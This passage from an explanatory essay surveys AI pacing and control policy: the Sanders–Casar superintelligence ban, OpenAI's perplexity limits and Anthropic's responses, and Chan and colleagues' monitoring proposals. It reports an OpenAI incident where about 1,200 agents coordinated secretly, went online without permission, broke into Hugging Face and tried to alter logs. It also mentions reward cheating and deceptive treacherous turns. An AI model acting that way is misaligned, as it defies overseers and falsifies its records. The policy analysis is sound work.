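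The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

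The most contentious part of the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that the sponsors say today's models can automate such research, so the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. Casar wants to halt AI that replaces people in developing new AI, but he says the bill would not pause all AI. Any good coding model can automate some AI research, so a workable law would have to set a limit on how much a model can automate.

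Banning a capacity before it has done any harm makes sense if the first serious failure could be irreversible, but looks excessive to anyone who expects time to recover from mistakes. Critics also object to a pause that binds only American companies. The bill would make international agreements and export controls a goal of US policy, but the pause would take effect whether or not they were in place.

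The bill has not become law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027. Even if it passed, President Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", although Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* notes that he seemed to mean AI in general. Casar now also favours a "skinny bill" that targets only recursive self-improvement, and he thinks some Republicans might support it.

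### Slowing down

The case for pacing is that learning to control AI takes time, and faster progress leaves less of it. On this view, developers should keep AI below certain levels of capability until safety research catches up. This assumes that the danger grows gradually enough for there to be a safe level at which to wait, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. It also assumes that somebody can identify that level and that competitors will wait there too.

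On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed such limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate, beginning with evidence that people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it.

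Their main measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the measure on 22 November. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits* (2026), one milestone he has in mind for passing a limit is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

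Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable, as with the Claude Sonnet models that differed in ability but hardly at all in predicting text.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, whose gains the limit would largely miss. This may be his most serious point. Christiano blames models' cheating on rewarding them for high scores, so a rule meant to keep AI controllable could make it less controllable. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which partly answers the objection. But the more the proposal relies on those evaluations, the less it offers a simple common measure.

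Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Hours earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a law instead of an agreement among companies. Under that law, public agencies or licensed testers could block training or deployment, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

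A compulsory wait between large steps would set a minimum time for each cycle of the feedback loop, provided companies could not avoid the rule by dividing one large step into many small ones. With a 90-day wait, a company could take at most four large steps a year, however fast its research became.

Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but verification would be difficult because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. A company that secretly continued could take the lead from those that stopped. An agreement would also have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

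### Watching for an explosion

In September 2026 Chan and colleagues gave policymakers three priorities: find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. The first can be justified with much weaker premises than a ban, because someone who thinks an explosion has only a 5 per cent chance of happening can still want to know if one is starting.

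Under the first priority, companies would report standard figures to governments and auditors, such as the share of research contributions that AI makes, the pace of algorithmic improvement and the breakdown of research spending. Existing reporting laws mostly don't capture this information, because they either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify what to report. Chan and colleagues also suggest placing outside inspectors inside some companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power stations.

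Monitoring helps only if the warning comes in time and somebody can act on it. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, research becomes ten times faster within 17 months. A regulator would receive only one report in that time if reports were annual, or five if they were quarterly. Passing a new law after the third quarterly report might take longer than the rest of the acceleration.

For this reason, their second priority is to prepare in advance to intervene. Governments could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, arrange with data centres to pause particular AI research jobs, and require some tests to run on networks with no outside connection. The last idea is a response to an incident at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. They coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission,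 broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions.

Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse such powers, for example by using badly designed rules to slow every company except a favourite. Their third priority therefore includes safeguards against the state as well as emergency plans and medical defences. They suggest requiring government AI to follow the law and giving citizens' groups access to AI that could help them detect abuses.

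Anthropic's safety policy shows why the timing of a warning matters. It includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company can meet by either observing or expecting a sufficient speed-up. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing that judgment on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

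METR had estimated five days earlier that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. But a faster pace doesn't prove that the current models caused it, and Anthropic did not base its decision on that claim. Acting on a forecast is sensible if safeguards take months to build and each model arrives sooner than the last. However, outsiders can check a company's private forecast less easily than an observation, so they can't readily tell whether the company has declared the threshold too early or too late.

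### Getting there first

OpenAI's founders thought a developer had to lead to have influence. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI says it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promises that if a careful, well-intentioned project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and help it. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) adds that stopping AGI development forever is neither possible nor desirable because the benefits are so great.

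Anthropic similarly justifies not stopping alone by arguing that a pause by one company would change who is in front but wouldn't create the international process needed for a wider slowdown. President Trump has applied the argument to countries, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". People worried about misalignment dispute his assumption that the winner would control the AI.

The companies' argument also assumes that a careful developer in the race reduces the danger by more than the extra competition increases it. Suppose a careless company would run a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe in building superintelligence, and a careful one 20 per cent. If the careful company joins the race and wins half the time, the overall risk falls to 30 per cent. But if the competition makes both companies rush, adding 15 percentage points to each figure, the overall risk is 45 per cent. That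 is higher than the 40 per cent risk without the careful company, so it should have stayed out. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports the main charge, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, who could agree that Anthropic's conduct didn't match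 its warnings without agreeing about the danger.

Anthropic's position is consistent if pausing alone would achieve little, but every company can promise to stop once the others do. Diario TI reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown.

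### How little depends on the galaxies

The public case for these policies barely depends on cosmic stakes. Sanders calls AI an existential threat to humanity, and Casar warns that it could kill countless people. Chan and colleagues mention extinction as an extreme outcome, but they base their recommendations on speed, loss of control and the erosion of checks on power. OpenAI's pacing proposal and Anthropic's account of self-improvement also concern control on Earth. In its 2023 post, OpenAI hopes that humanity will "maximally flourish in the universe", but no policy in the post depends on that hope. Yudkowsky and Soares need only the premise that everyone alive would die.

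Someone who rejects Bostrom's moral argument about possible future lives can therefore support any of these policies. Evidence that the feedback loop is weak would matter more, because it would undermine the case for hurrying, but there would still be a case for regulating AI that becomes dangerous slowly.

### Objections to motives and to truth

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres criticize the whole effort to build artificial general intelligence in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). They trace this effort through transhumanism, longtermism and related movements to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, talk of saving humanity helps companies avoid responsibility for harms they are already causing, such as discrimination and the concentration of power.

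In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used survey experiments with 10,800 people to test whether warnings about extinction crowd out concern about those harms. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured public concern, so they can't rule out competition for research money or legislators' time. Some measures address both kinds of risk, since an inspector looking for signs of an intelligence explosion can also find security failures and abuses of power.

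Another complaint is that the warnings are advertising. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) says that a product which might end civilisation sounds powerful enough to transform a customer's business. AI companies do have an incentive to make their products sound powerful, and Anthropic's announcement about its threshold appeared in a document for investors shortly before its shares went on sale. But Good published his argument in 1965, when there was no AI product to sell. Several employees of leading AI companies have also endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill, which threatens their employers' main business.

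A bad motive matters when people have to take a company's word for the evidence, as they do with staff surveys and redacted data on research speed, but it doesn't make an argument false. Bias could also lead a company to understate the risk, as it did in Anthropic's August risk report, where the public version sounded less alarming than the private one. Independent access to the data would help with bias in either direction, but proof that executives were sincere would not.

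Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but not one that is supposed to do everything, so they urge researchers to build only the first kind. On this point they are closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than to the companies, although they reject the outlook behind the intelligence explosion argument.

They also see the promise of utopia and the fear of apocalypse as parts of the same outlook, and other critics have compared the singularity to religious prophecy. The resemblance doesn't show whether AI can speed up its own development, but it is a fair reason to be wary of predictions that no evidence could disprove. Some forecasts can be tested, though. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and was wrong, and Clark's forecast of an AI that can build its own successor by the end of 2028 could also prove wrong.

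Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue its own goals, is harder to test. Critics are right to object if bad behaviour is taken as proof of the danger but good behaviour is never counted as evidence against it. Researchers can answer this objection by looking for hidden goals inside models and by saying beforehand which results would reassure them.
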